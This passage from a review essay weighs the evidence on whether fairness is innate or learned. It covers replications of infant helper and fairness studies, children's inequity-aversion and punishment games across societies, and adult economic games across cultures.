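So even if the preference is real, seven or eight such studies should fail for every one that succeeds. The successful study will also overstate the preference, because it needs at least 13 of 16 infants, or 81%, to succeed. Publication bias can therefore make a modest preference look strong and consistent. A single failure with 16 infants is also very weak evidence against the preference. Detecting a 64% preference four times out of five takes roughly 100 infants. For a 58% preference, Tan puts the number at 224, far more than any study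 in that analysis tested.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the original hill result, though. If 64% of infants prefer helpers, at least 26 out of 28 would choose the helper in only about one in 2,000 experiments. Either the original puppet show was unusually good at bringing out the preference, or something else about it, such as the bouncing, drew infants to the helper.

### One large test and several smaller ones

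ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant laboratories, set out to test the finding with a sample larger than any single laboratory could recruit. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues preregistered the study, known as ManyBabies 4, and published it in 2024 as *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. Hamlin helped to lead it. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, using the same animated films of the hill. Some infants saw a character help or hinder the climber. Others saw a nonsocial version in which the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, to check whether infants simply like whoever pushes things upward.

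The analysis included 567 infants. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper, and in the nonsocial version, 55.85% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed significantly from 50% or from the other. If about half the infants saw the social version, the margin of error on the helper figure is around six percentage points, so the true preference for the helper in these films is unlikely to be much above 55%. That is below both Tan's estimate and the 64% from the other meta-analyses.

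The study left out 44% of the infants it tested, which is not far from normal for this method. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), a smaller repeat of the hill experiment, left out 19 of 51 infants, seven of them because they made no choice. Infants who make no choice may have no preference, so leaving them out could make a preference look more common than it is. Tan checked for this and found that studies with more non-choosers did not report significantly larger effects.

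Schlingloff and colleagues had unusually close help from the original laboratory. Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo supplied the films, and Hamlin watched recordings of pilot sessions, suggested changes and confirmed before the main test that the procedure was close enough to her own. The journal had agreed in advance to publish the study whatever the result. Sixteen of the 32 infants chose the helper, compared with 23 of 32 when Woo and Hamlin used the same films.

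The two results conflict less than they seem. If the true rate is 64%, then 16 or fewer infants in a group of 32 will choose the helper about 7% of the time. Across the two laboratories, 39 of 64 infants (61%) chose the helper. Schlingloff's study is good evidence against the near-unanimous preference reported in 2007, but only modest evidence against a weak preference.

Another of Hamlin and Wynn's experiments, published in *Young infants prefer prosocial to antisocial others* (2011), has had a similar history. In it, a puppet tries to open a box, and one character helps while another slams the lid. An online atlas of replications lists three repeats of the study, two of which failed and one of which had mixed results. The most recent, *Do 9-month-old infants prefer prosocial others?* (Rimol, Pfuhl and colleagues, 2026), tested nine-month-olds in Norway and on Java. The helper was preferred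 by 58% of the 24 Norwegian infants and 57% of the 30 Javanese infants, and neither figure differed significantly from chance. Both figures are almost exactly what Tan's estimate predicts, but the samples are too small to distinguish a 58% preference from no preference.

### The case for the defence

Defenders of the original finding can point out that ManyBabies 4 used films, while the infants in the 2007 study watched a live show. Tan and *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited* both found that the format made a difference, and in Tan's analysis live shows had larger effects. Margoni and Surian had found no significant difference. Blaming the films is also difficult for anyone who wants to defend infant fairness, because several of the main fairness studies used films or cartoons. If infants' preferences are hard to detect with films, it is puzzling that they were detected with a cartoon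 bear and lion.

The infants' age is a weaker defence. The age range in ManyBabies 4 includes both original age groups. Films may suit older infants better, since Woo and Hamlin had recommended theirs for infants over 12 months. But Schlingloff and colleagues tested 15-month-olds with those films and still found no preference.

A third reply is that the infants may have seen the events too few times. Hamlin's original procedure repeated the events until an infant's looking time had fallen by half, a sign that the infant had taken them in. Schlingloff and colleagues showed every infant six events, and looking time fell by only 22%. However, infants whose looking time fell further were no more likely to choose the helper, and Woo and Hamlin had also succeeded with six events. ManyBabies 4's *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) also reports no significant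 effect of whether looking time had fallen by half, but the data favour "no effect" by a factor of only 1.73, which is weak evidence.

In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), Michael Frank, who co-authored ManyBabies 4, considers two explanations for the result. Either the original finding was a false positive or came from some flaw in the display, or the preference exists but these films, which may have been too fast, did not bring it out. Testing a thousand infants can give a very precise estimate for one set of films without showing what would happen with another. Frank keeps both explanations open but admits that the second is not very comforting, because a large group of experts tried to design a display that would work and could not.

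The second explanation can be tested if its defenders commit to details in advance. They would need to specify a display that should produce the preference, then have outside laboratories show it to at least 100 infants, and preferably more than 200. They would also need a nonsocial version that does not produce the same choices. If they instead explained each failure afterwards by some feature of the display, the claim could not be refuted.

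### What others have repeated for fairness

A direct replication follows the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a new way. Most of the support for infant fairness comes from conceptual replications, many by the groups that reported the original effects.

| Finding | Who has reported it | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Longer looking at a 3:1 split, from 12 to 15 months | Sommerville's laboratory; Meristo, Szepanski and Strid | At 12 to 15 months, one study found it only in infants with siblings |
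| Longer looking at a 2:0 split in the first year | Meristo, Strid and Surian; the Illinois laboratory | In the Illinois data, the effect shrinks by more than half if infants who looked for the maximum time are put back |
| Choosing a fair distributor in the second year | Surian and his collaborators; Sommerville's laboratory | Small groups |
| Preferring a distributor that tried to be fair, at 4 and 9 months | Geraci, Surian and Simion | Closely related experiments by one group |
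| Expecting rewards to reflect work | The Illinois laboratory; Wang and Henderson in Auckland | Different tasks, so neither directly repeats the other |

The Illinois laboratory and Meristo, Strid and Surian both found that infants looked longer at a 2:0 split. The Illinois laboratory used live puppets and the other group used cartoons, so a quirk of one display cannot explain why their results agree. The Swedish work on 3:1 splits is not fully independent evidence, because Meristo and Strid have also published with Surian. The 12 fairness results in Margoni and Surian's meta-analysis come from only five reports, all by Surian and his collaborators or by Sommerville's laboratory. Margoni and Surian also chose the studies themselves, knowing what the analysis was meant to test.

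Failed conceptual replications are easy to dismiss. If infants do not choose the fair distributor in a new cartoon, the researcher can conclude that the cartoon was confusing and try another. Readers then hear only about the cartoons that worked. Before ManyBabies 4, the preference for helpers had more support of this kind than the preference for fair distributors has now. Schlingloff and colleagues list successful experiments in which characters opened boxes, returned dropped balls, knocked objects off shelves or shielded victims from attack. Yet ManyBabies 4, a large, preregistered test of the hill scenario, found no evidence of a preference for helpers.

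A paper's title can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In 2021, undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, published a reanalysis of the data from *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy* and called it a replication, though they tested no new infants. In the original study, infants could take a toy from a fair or an unfair distributor, and 11 of 14 thirteen-month-olds and 13 of 16 seventeen-month-olds chose the fair distributor. The reanalysis unsurprisingly produced the same result.

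Their report does make the original study easier to assess. In the younger group, 11 of 14 infants chose the fair distributor, which is significant only in a one-tailed test. Infants choosing at random would produce a split at least this uneven 5.7% of the time. With both ages combined, 24 of 30 chose the fair distributor, which would be unlikely if they chose at random. But the original researchers excluded another 19 infants, 11 of them because they did not respond. An outside laboratory could learn much more by running the same procedure with 100 new infants than by inventing another variation.

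None of the three ManyBabies projects that finished in 2024 tested fair distribution. The other two tested how infants understand other people's beliefs and how they learn abstract patterns. Individual laboratories may still have directly repeated the fairness experiments without publishing the results. Zeng and colleagues did at least preregister their two experiments. Their finding about aggressors was significant only in the first, so even a result from 160 infants can lose significance when the same group tests it again.

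### Is looking time any more dependable?

The evidence that infants *expect* fair division comes from looking times, so doubts about manual choice do not automatically apply to it. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. The studies tested whether infants look longer at events such as a ball hanging in mid-air or someone taking a needlessly roundabout route to a goal, but none tested fairness.

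On average, infants looked at the unexpected event for 2.1 seconds longer than at the expected one, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary from infant to infant). Kunin and colleagues found mixed evidence of publication bias, and two corrections for it lowered the difference to 0.17 and 0.23 standard deviations. In 62 of the 76 studies, infants looked longer at the unexpected event on average. At least for falling objects and simple actions, this is a good answer to critics who say that infants look longer at expected events about as often as at unexpected ones.

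Kunin and colleagues also tested whether infants were merely responding to a new picture. They compared looking at the unexpected event with looking at an event that was visually new but expected. The faster infants had lost interest in the earlier scenes, the more strongly they reacted to the new picture, but their reaction to the unexpected event was no stronger. Younger infants reacted more strongly to the unexpected event, but not to the new picture. The two reactions therefore seem to have at least partly separate causes, as they would if infants form expectations about what they see.

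The method can work, but its typical effect is small. Infants in these studies looked about 1.25 times as long at the unexpected event as at the expected one. In the Illinois experiments with two cookies, nine-month-olds looked 1.55 times as long at the unequal split, and four-month-olds 2.1 times as long. Unequal division may surprise infants more than a floating ball does, or the larger effects may be due to the experiments' design. Tan's analysis of looking-time studies of helping, fairness and similar behaviour found larger effects when each infant saw only one of the outcomes, as in Illinois, than when each saw both, but only four studies used the one-outcome design.

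Adding back the Illinois infants who looked for the maximum time lowers both ratios to between 1.15 and 1.2, close to the usual size for this method. An outside laboratory repeating the experiment should plan for an effect of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.29 standard deviations, a study in which each infant sees one split needs about 190 infants per group, compared with ten per group in the Illinois study.

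## When do children give something up for fairness, and does it depend on where they grow up?

Children who share their own stickers give something up, unlike infants who watch someone divide cookies between two puppets. Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, compared what children say about sharing with what they do. At a science museum in Boston, they gave children aged 3 to 8 four scented stickers each. One group could put any number in an envelope for a child who would visit later. A second group only said how many they should give, and a third predicted how many they would give if they had the chance. The table shows the averages.

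| Age | Should give | Would give | Gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 |

The youngest children said they should give almost half, but gave one sticker in eight. They guessed that another child had left them 2.8 stickers out of four, so they did not expect others to be selfish. Children of that age also predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, so they had not planned to share and then given in to temptation. Children with better impulse control were no more generous than others of the same age. Smith and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds know the rule and that it influences them more as they get older, but this describes the change without explaining it.

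After sharing, the children gave their reasons. Of the reasons that could be classified, 20% mentioned fairness or kindness at age 3 to 4, and 81% did at age 7 to 8. In a statistical model, this shift accounted for the whole effect of age on sharing. But a child who has just given away half her stickers is likely to say she wanted to be fair, so the reasons may describe the choices without having caused them. The groups were also small, with just 11 of the youngest children deciding about real stickers.

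### Equal shares, mainly for classmates

A child who gives away a sweet may want equality or may just want the other child to have more. Fehr, Bernhard and Rockenbach (2008), in *Egalitarianism in young children*, separated these motives by offering three choices to 229 Swiss children aged 3 to 8. In each, the child could choose one sweet for herself and one for an anonymous partner. The alternative was two for herself and none for the partner in the sharing game, one for herself and none for the partner in the prosocial game, and one for herself and two for the partner in the envy game. The child had to give up a sweet to make the split equal only in the sharing game.

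When the partner came from their own playschool, kindergarten or school, 9% of 3- to 4-year-olds, 22% of 5- to 6-year-olds and 45% of 7- to 8-year-olds chose equality in the sharing game. In the two games where choosing equality meant giving up nothing, the younger children's choices did not differ significantly from chance. By age 7 to 8, 78% chose equality in the prosocial game and 80% in the envy game.

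In the envy game, the older children could have given the partner an extra sweet without losing any of their own, but most refused. They wanted equal amounts, even when that left the partner with less, so greater kindness alone doesn't explain their choices. The proportion of children who gave the partner as much as possible in both games where giving left them with no fewer sweets fell from 43% at ages 3–4 to 16% at ages 7–8.

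The children also cared who the partner was. Only 12% of 7- to 8-year-olds shared when the partner came from a different school. Fehr and colleagues suggest that teachers may pass on a rule of equality, but they also mention theories in which altruism and favouritism towards one's own group evolved together. Children without siblings were 28% more likely to share, which doesn't fit well with the idea that children learn to share by dividing things with brothers and sisters.

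*Verification report* (2024) reanalysed the original data and found that a key variable had been coded backwards. After the correction, one test of the group effect in the sharing game no longer clearly held up, but the main conclusions did. A reanalysis cannot show whether other children would behave the same way.

### Throwing away the odd one out

In 2012, Alex Shaw and Kristina Olson reported that 6- to 8-year-olds would rather throw away a leftover item than keep it and have more than another child. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (2023), Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues repeated the experiment, using an odd number of erasers, with 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8. They found the same behaviour, including in five-year-olds.

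In a further experiment, the Finnish children divided five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger, so they could make the shares equal only by throwing one away. Antfolk and colleagues found no sign that children wasted less when a relative, or someone who might return the favour, could benefit.

*Preschoolers Favor Their Ingroup When Resources Are Limited* cites a study in which children divided an odd number of items between two anonymous recipients. American children preferred to discard the extra item, while Ugandan children gave it to one of the recipients. Two people who both care about fairness will disagree about what to do here if one hates waste and the other dislikes inequality.

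### How the inequity game works

The inequity game uses the same equipment to test how children react to getting less than another child and to getting more. Two children sit facing each other across an apparatus with two trays and two levers. An experimenter puts sweets in the trays, and one child, the actor, decides for both. If the actor pulls the green lever, each child gets the sweets in their own tray, and if the actor pulls the red lever, neither child gets any.

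Some offers are equal, with one sweet each. In the unequal offers, some actors get one sweet and their partner gets four (1–4), while other actors get four and their partner gets one (4–1). Some children refuse offers because they enjoy pulling the red lever, so researchers compare how often children refuse unequal and equal offers. Refusing the 1–4 offer more often than the equal one is called disadvantageous inequity aversion, and refusing the 4–1 offer more often than the equal one is called advantageous inequity aversion.

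Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how different these refusals are. Accepting one sweet while the partner gets four has a utility of 1 − 3α, so anyone with an α above one third should refuse, and the average adult α is 0.467. Accepting four sweets while the partner gets one has a utility of 4 − 3β, so only someone with a β above 1.33 should refuse. That is above the limit Fehr and Schmidt set for β, so if their formula describes how children value sweets, no child should refuse the 4–1 offer. Children who do refuse may be following a rule, or may not want to look greedy in front of the other child.

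### Seven societies, and two more

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, had 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 play the game. Children in all seven societies refused to get less than their partner, but only those in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused to get more, and only when they were several years older. Guerra, Mesurado and Solovey (2025), in *Development of inequity aversion in argentine children in different SES populations*, repeated the game with 297 children aged 5 to 12. They also cite results from China and give the ages at which children in the original seven societies began refusing.

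| Where | Refused to get less from about age | Refused to get more? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Boston) | 4–6 | Yes |
| Canada (a small town) | 4–6 | Yes |
| Uganda (villages) | 6–8 | Yes |
| India (villages) | 6–8 | No |
| Peru (villages) | 6–8 | No |
| Senegal (Dakar) | 6–8 | No |
| Mexico (a Maya village) | 10 | No |
| China | 5 | Yes, from about 7 |
| Argentina, middle-income | 5 | No |
| Argentina, low-income | 9 | No |

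Blake and colleagues suggest that children may refuse a smaller share because they are applying a rule of fairness to themselves, or because they don't want a rival to get ahead. The second explanation would fit the late age at which children in Mexico began refusing, if children in that close-knit village compete less. Frustration may also play a part. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* cites evidence that people reject the smaller share even when doing so takes nothing away from anyone else. Refusing a smaller share, the reaction that appeared everywhere, may therefore have the least to do with fairness.

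It is harder to explain why some children refuse the larger share. Blake and colleagues suggest that Western children encounter norms of equality more consistently, and note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers. The Chinese result is hard to explain this way. Blake and colleagues also suggest that children learn such norms where people often trade with strangers, since adults in those places tend to make more equal offers in economic games. This explanation does not fit neatly either, because children accepted the larger share in Dakar, a city of three million where many people work in trade and services, but refused it in Ugandan farming villages.

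A "no" in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks that children in that society lack the preference. Blake and colleagues tested 437 children with the 4–1 offer, an average of about 62 per society, spread over many ages. They could easily have missed a preference that only some of the older children have. In Argentina, refusals of the 4–1 offer seemed to rise with age in both income groups, but the increase was not statistically significant.

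The Argentine results also depended on the order of the offers. Children who saw the equal offers first refused the 4–1 offers more often than the equal ones, as they would if they disliked getting the larger share. Those who saw the 4–1 offers first refused the equal offers more often, perhaps because one sweet was disappointing after several rounds of four. Averaging the two orders hides both reactions, so the overall result does not show that these children were indifferent to getting the larger share.

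### Paying to stop someone else's greed

In the inequity game, children who object to unfairness may still accept an unfair split because they don't want to give up four sweets. Another test is whether children will give up something of their own to punish a child who was unfair to someone else. In *Across six societies children engage in costly third-party punishment of unfair sharing*, McAuliffe, Bangayan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 535 children aged 5 to 15 in Canada, India, Peru, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu.

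Each child heard about another child who had divided six sweets with a partner, either keeping all six or keeping three. The participant could let the division stand by putting one of her own sweets in a green container, or cancel it by putting one in a red container. If she cancelled it, neither of the other children got anything. In one version she lost any sweets she put in the red container, and in the other she got them all back. Both options involved moving a sweet, so children who just wanted to do something had no reason to prefer punishing.

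In all six countries, children cancelled the selfish division more often than the equal one, but the size of the difference varied widely. Judging from the analysis for each country, the odds of cancelling were about 50 times higher for a selfish division than for an equal one in Canada, 8 times higher in the United States, 4 times in Peru and India, and less than twice as high in Uganda. The gap widened with age in Canada, India, Peru and the United States. It narrowed in Vanuatu, though urban and rural children there behaved very differently.

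In India and Peru, the children in the punishment study came from the same areas as those in the inequity game. Children in the inequity game had accepted four sweets while a partner got one, but those in the punishment study were willing to punish a child who kept everything. In Uganda, where children had refused the larger share, those in the punishment study distinguished least between selfish and equal divisions when punishing. Refusing an advantage therefore does not seem to be a good measure of how much children object to unfairness in general. However, the two tests used different children and different amounts, and the recipient of a selfish division in the punishment study got nothing, while the partner in the inequity game got one sweet.

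Canadian and American children punished more when punishing required no sacrifice, but Ugandan children punished selfishness more when they had to give something up. McAuliffe and colleagues had predicted the opposite of the Ugandan result, and they had not preregistered the study, so that result needs to be replicated before anyone bases an explanation on it.

### When children begin to follow local adults

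If children learn how much to give from the people around them, their behaviour should become more like that of local adults as they grow up. In a 2013 study of six societies, Bailey House and colleagues found that as children approached middle childhood, they became less willing in every society to share when it meant giving something up. After that, children's behaviour diverged between societies as it became more like that of local adults. Sharing that didn't require giving anything up became more common with age and varied little between societies. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, a review of such work, places the start of the divergence between societies at around ages 7 to 10.

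House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied eight societies to find out why sharing differs between them. What other people in their society judged to be the correct choice predicted how generous adults were. As children grew up, they became responsive to unfamiliar norms in a similar way in all eight societies, and differences in sharing between the societies emerged over the same period of middle childhood. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop the same psychology for learning norms, and that their behaviour differs because the norms differ.

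The timing alone would be weak support for this, since many abilities improve in middle childhood. Experiments that change what children hear about the norm are stronger evidence. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* describes one in which German 6- to 9-year-olds shared more often when the experimenter told them they could share as they thought they should than when the experimenter told them they could share as they wished.

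House's group also tested whether children from Argentina, Ecuador, Germany, India and the United States would adopt any norm they heard. As McAuliffe and colleagues describe it, some children heard that selfishness was bad and punishing it was good, some heard the same about equal sharing, and others heard that everything was acceptable. The children could then give something up to punish someone who had shared equally or selfishly. What they had heard affected their choices, but they followed the norm against selfishness more readily than the norm against equal sharing.

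Children with no leaning either way should have followed both norms equally. Their leaning could be inborn or come from years of adults telling them to share. To show that it is inborn, a nativist would need to find the same leaning in children who had grown up with the opposite norm, but researchers are unlikely to find a society where children have heard only that equal sharing is wrong.

### Does starting late mean that children learn it?

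Children begin to refuse the larger share at around eight, but this late start does not prove that they learn to do so, since beards also appear late and are not learned. An aversion that matured by itself, however, should appear everywhere at roughly the same age. If the differences between societies are real, something in children's surroundings must either bring the aversion out or hold it back. This is good evidence against an inborn rule of "don't take more than others" that needs no local support, but it does not count against an inborn ability to learn local rules, which House and colleagues propose.

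Children who accept the larger share may still have a sense of fairness. The red lever destroys five sweets, and a child who thinks wasting food is worse than having too much won't pull it. She may also plan to even things out later. Researchers could test whether waste is the reason by adding a lever that moves the extra sweets to the partner's tray. If children in Peru or Senegal used it, the original game would have been measuring their attitude to waste. If they still kept the four sweets, the difference between societies would much more likely be a difference in fairness. Some of these children may come to refuse the larger share as teenagers or adults.

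### Swedish, Kikuyu and Samburu infants

Experience might shape ideas of fairness long before children can share. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution*, by Marek Meristo and Henriette Zeidler, is a rare test of this outside the West. They compared 16 infants from Gothenburg, Sweden, with 17 Kikuyu and 21 Samburu infants from Kenya, all aged 12 to 20 months. The Samburu mostly live by herding, and their social standing depends largely on age and sex. The Kikuyu, many of whom are farmers, have a less pronounced hierarchy and more Western-style schooling.

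Meristo and Zeidler expected Swedish infants to see more equal division at home than Samburu infants do, with Kikuyu infants in between. Each infant watched a cartoon circle carry two strawberries behind a screen. The screen then disappeared to show either one strawberry in front of each of two triangles or both in front of one triangle. An eye tracker measured how long the infant kept looking.

As predicted, Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal split, Samburu infants looked longer at the equal one, and Kikuyu infants looked about equally long at both. The three groups paid similar attention to the cartoon as a whole, so the Kenyan infants had not lost interest in an unfamiliar screen. Meristo and Zeidler suggest that Samburu adults balance what they give each other over long relationships, so an infant sees many unequal gifts without seeing how they balance out. Other research has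 found that older Samburu and Kikuyu children do not divide things equally among themselves or regard equal division as a general norm.

If the finding is right, experience has already influenced children's expectations about fairness by their second birthday. But each infant saw only one outcome, so each of the six averages comes from only about nine infants. The Swedish difference was 1.35 standard deviations and the Samburu difference was 1.01. Both are more than three times the typical effect for objects and simple actions, so they are probably exaggerated.

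The Samburu result can also be interpreted the opposite way, because infants sometimes look longer at what they expect when a scene is hard to follow. If the cartoon was harder to follow for infants who rarely see screens, their longer looking at the equal split could mean that they expected it. Similar attention overall makes this less likely but does not rule it out. Meristo and Zeidler call for independent confirmation and for direct observation of how Samburu families divide things, which they inferred from descriptions of the society.

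Samburu infants may have lost an expectation of equality by 12 to 20 months, or they may never have had one. A larger study could also help distinguish these possibilities by testing Samburu and Swedish infants at four months and again at 16 months. If both groups looked longer at the unequal split at four months and only the Samburu infants no longer did so at 16 months, that would favour an early expectation that experience can overturn.

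## How far do adults differ between societies, and do genes explain any of the difference?

As children grow up, their sharing becomes more like that of the adults around them, so differences between adults across societies show how much local custom can affect sharing. In most early ultimatum games, the players were university students, whose offers varied little from one country to another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and a team of field researchers therefore ran the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers.

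Their first report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), found that behavior in all 15 societies departed from what a model of pure self-interest predicts, and in more ways than students' behavior had. Mean offers ranged from 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and responders often rejected these offers.

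Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain those refusals, because nobody with a β below 1 would reject an offer of more than half. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, suggest that the players were thinking of gifts. In these New Guinea societies, someone who accepts a large gift must reciprocate when the giver chooses, and ranks below the giver until then. A generous offer from an unknown person may therefore look like a burden.

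Offers were higher in societies that traded more and in those where people gained more by working together. Lamalera fits the second pattern because its people hunt whales, which takes a group.

### Markets, religion and community size

For a second round, the team returned to five of the societies, replaced the other ten and used better measures. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports the results for 2,148 people, who played for a day's local wage. The team measured market integration as the share of calories that a household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The figure was zero among the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, and 100% in Accra and Missouri.

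Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game. In the third-party punishment game, one player divides, say, 100 dollars with a second player, who has no choice but to accept the division. A third player, who has 50 dollars, can spend 10 of them to reduce the divider's money by 30. A purely selfish third player would never spend the 10 dollars.

| Game | Range of mean offers | Predicted rise from buying no food to buying all of it | Predicted rise for Muslims and Christians |
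|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 26–47% | 17 points | 6 points |
| Ultimatum | 25–51% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Third-party punishment | 20–43% | 11 points | under 1 point |

The market result is much better supported than the religious one. Only about a tenth of the sample practised a local religion or none, and most of them lived in a few places. When the team controlled for differences between continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared, but the effect of markets remained.

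Larger communities punished more. The statistical model predicts that the most common response is to accept any offer in a community of 50, and to insist on half in a community of 5,000, which is slightly larger than any in the study. Henrich and colleagues expected this because gossip can deter bad behavior in a small camp but works badly among thousands. Their measure counts only refusals of offers up to half, so it leaves out refusals of more generous offers, which occurred among the Au.

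Henrich and colleagues conclude that fairness towards strangers is not solely the product of an innate psychology but also depends on norms that spread as societies grew. This conclusion is specifically about strangers. Hadza hunters share meat widely within their camps, so their low offers in the games don't mean that they lack ideas about sharing. The games use cash and anonymous partners, so a Hadza player can't judge what he owes by kinship and long acquaintance, as he normally would.

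### How much weight can 15 societies bear?

People who have never seen an economic experiment may misunderstand it. Henrich and colleagues taught each participant individually and tested their understanding before play, and differences in understanding had no measurable effect on choices. But a player who knows the rules must still decide whether the money is more like a gift, a wage or a lucky find. The researchers largely accept this, since they think the games bring out local norms for dealing with outsiders. On that view, a low offer shows which custom a player thought relevant but is a poor measure of how much he cares about fairness in general.

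Players may also doubt that their choices are secret. The team ran some sessions in which even the experimenter could not tell who had chosen what, and concluded that such doubts were unlikely to explain the main results. The pattern of offers supports this conclusion. The Hadza were among the least generous, even though they live in camps of about 40 people, where everyone knows everyone and fear of gossip should be greatest.

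It is harder to show that markets cause the higher offers. Places where people buy their food also tend to have more schools, roads and visitors. The link between markets and offers remained after controlling for education, income, wealth and several other factors, but an unmeasured difference could still be responsible. Causation could also run the other way, because people who treat strangers fairly will find it easier to trade with them. Henrich and colleagues expect markets and fairness to influence each other.

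The small number of societies also limits the conclusions. Norms belong to groups, so for this question the study has 15 data points rather than 2,148. Across the 15 societies, the correlation between market integration and mean dictator offers was 0.72, with a 95% range of 0.4 to 1.0, so the link could be anywhere from moderate to perfect. The Au were an exception in the first round, making high offers despite hardly trading. The team deliberately added a second New Guinea society, the Sursurunga, and found the same pattern there, so generous offers can arise without much trade. The statistical models also explain only 10 to 14% of the variation in individual offers within each game, even with all the other factors included.

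Comparing people within the same village avoids some of these problems. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023) did this in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents depend on the market economy and others live more by hunting and fishing. Those who took part in the market were more honest when cheating would hurt an anonymous person, and they treated strangers and fellow villagers alike. The others treated fellow villagers better than strangers. The study tested honesty rather than how people divide resources, and residents were not randomly assigned to their livelihoods, but it supports the link between markets and the treatment of strangers.

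Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, surveyed 64,000 people in 60 countries about a related question, how far their altruism extends beyond people close to them. The answers varied with a society's economic, political and religious organisation. Together with the Greenland result, this suggests that markets may extend fairness to more people, a weaker claim than that markets create fairness.

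### Which inequalities do people accept?

Nobody had earned the money in Henrich's games, so we can learn little from them about merit. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues studied merit directly in *Fairness Across the World* (2025), with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

In 2018, the polling company Gallup had each participant make a real decision about the pay of two online workers who had done a job. One worker had earned six dollars and the other nothing. The participant, who had no money at stake, could leave the earnings as they were, move part of the money or split it equally. Some participants learned that a lottery had picked the winner, and others that the winner had been more productive. For a third group, a lottery had again picked the winner, but half of any money taken from the winner would be lost,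 so an equal split left each worker with two dollars instead of three.

Almås and her colleagues scored each decision from 0 (an equal split) to 1 (everything to the winner). According to a 2020 presentation of *Fairness Across the World*, choosing the winner by merit instead of luck raised the average score by 0.26, equivalent to 26 in every 100 participants switching from an equal split to leaving all the money with the winner. Making redistribution wasteful, so that an equal split destroyed a third of the money, raised the score by only 0.05. Such losses, which economists have often cited to defend inequality, therefore had about a fifth of the effect of merit.

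People disagreed most about inequality caused by luck. When a lottery had decided who earned more, Norwegians accepted the least inequality and Chinese participants the most. According to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's description of the published results, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from chance. So people do not reject arbitrary inequality in every society.

People can accept the result of a lottery and still care about fairness. Both workers had the same chance and nobody cheated, so a participant who cares mainly about procedural fairness had nothing to correct. The experiment shows that many people accept inequality from a fair lottery, but it did not test how many would accept it if the winner had stolen the money or the draw had been rigged.

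In *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), Almås and her colleagues divide people into three types. Egalitarians equalise inequality whatever its source, meritocrats accept it when it comes from performance but not luck, and libertarians accept it in both cases. Each participant made only one decision, so the researchers estimated the proportions by comparing groups. If 30% of one group in a country accept inequality from luck and 70% of another group accept it from performance, they count the difference, 40%, as meritocrats.

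Meritocrats are more common in richer countries, with a correlation of 0.62 between their share and the logarithm of national income per head. The effect of merit was largest in Canada and Australia and smallest in India and China. People may adopt the meritocratic principle because they live under institutions that reward performance, or they may build such institutions because they already hold it.

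This doesn't make people in rich countries fairer in general, because participants outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepted more inequality than those inside it when it came from luck but less when it came from merit. When one worker had outperformed the other, participants in Bangladesh, Tanzania and Malawi made the most equal divisions. In that situation they were fairer than Norwegians if fairness means equal shares, but less fair if it means rewarding merit.

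Some of the apparent acceptance of luck in China may be a reluctance to interfere with other people's pay. In a redistribution experiment by Belguise, Huang and Mo, Chinese students left the division alone more often than French students did, whether it was initially very unequal or fairly equal. Among students who did change it, the Chinese distinguished between luck and merit much as the French did. Bertil Tungodden, one of Almås's co-authors, raises a further problem in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*: people in some cultures don't believe in luck, because they think everything that happens has a meaning.

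### Can experience change what people think is fair?

Adults in different countries also treat children differently. *Fair or Unfair?* (Urban, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided what to do when two children had completed the same task but only one had received money. Norwegians were far more likely to even out the money. Tungodden says the experiment included children as young as five. If these decisions reflect what adults do at home and at school, children in Shanghai and Norway see adults divide things very differently long before their own sharing diverges.

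That is only a plausible route for learning, but a few randomised experiments come closer to showing that experience matters. Almås and her colleagues cite an American trial that randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool or a control group. More than two years after the programme ended, the children who had attended were more egalitarian than the control group. Adults can change too, as in a laboratory experiment by Cassar and Klein where people who had lost a tournament later redistributed more to others who lost in a similar way.

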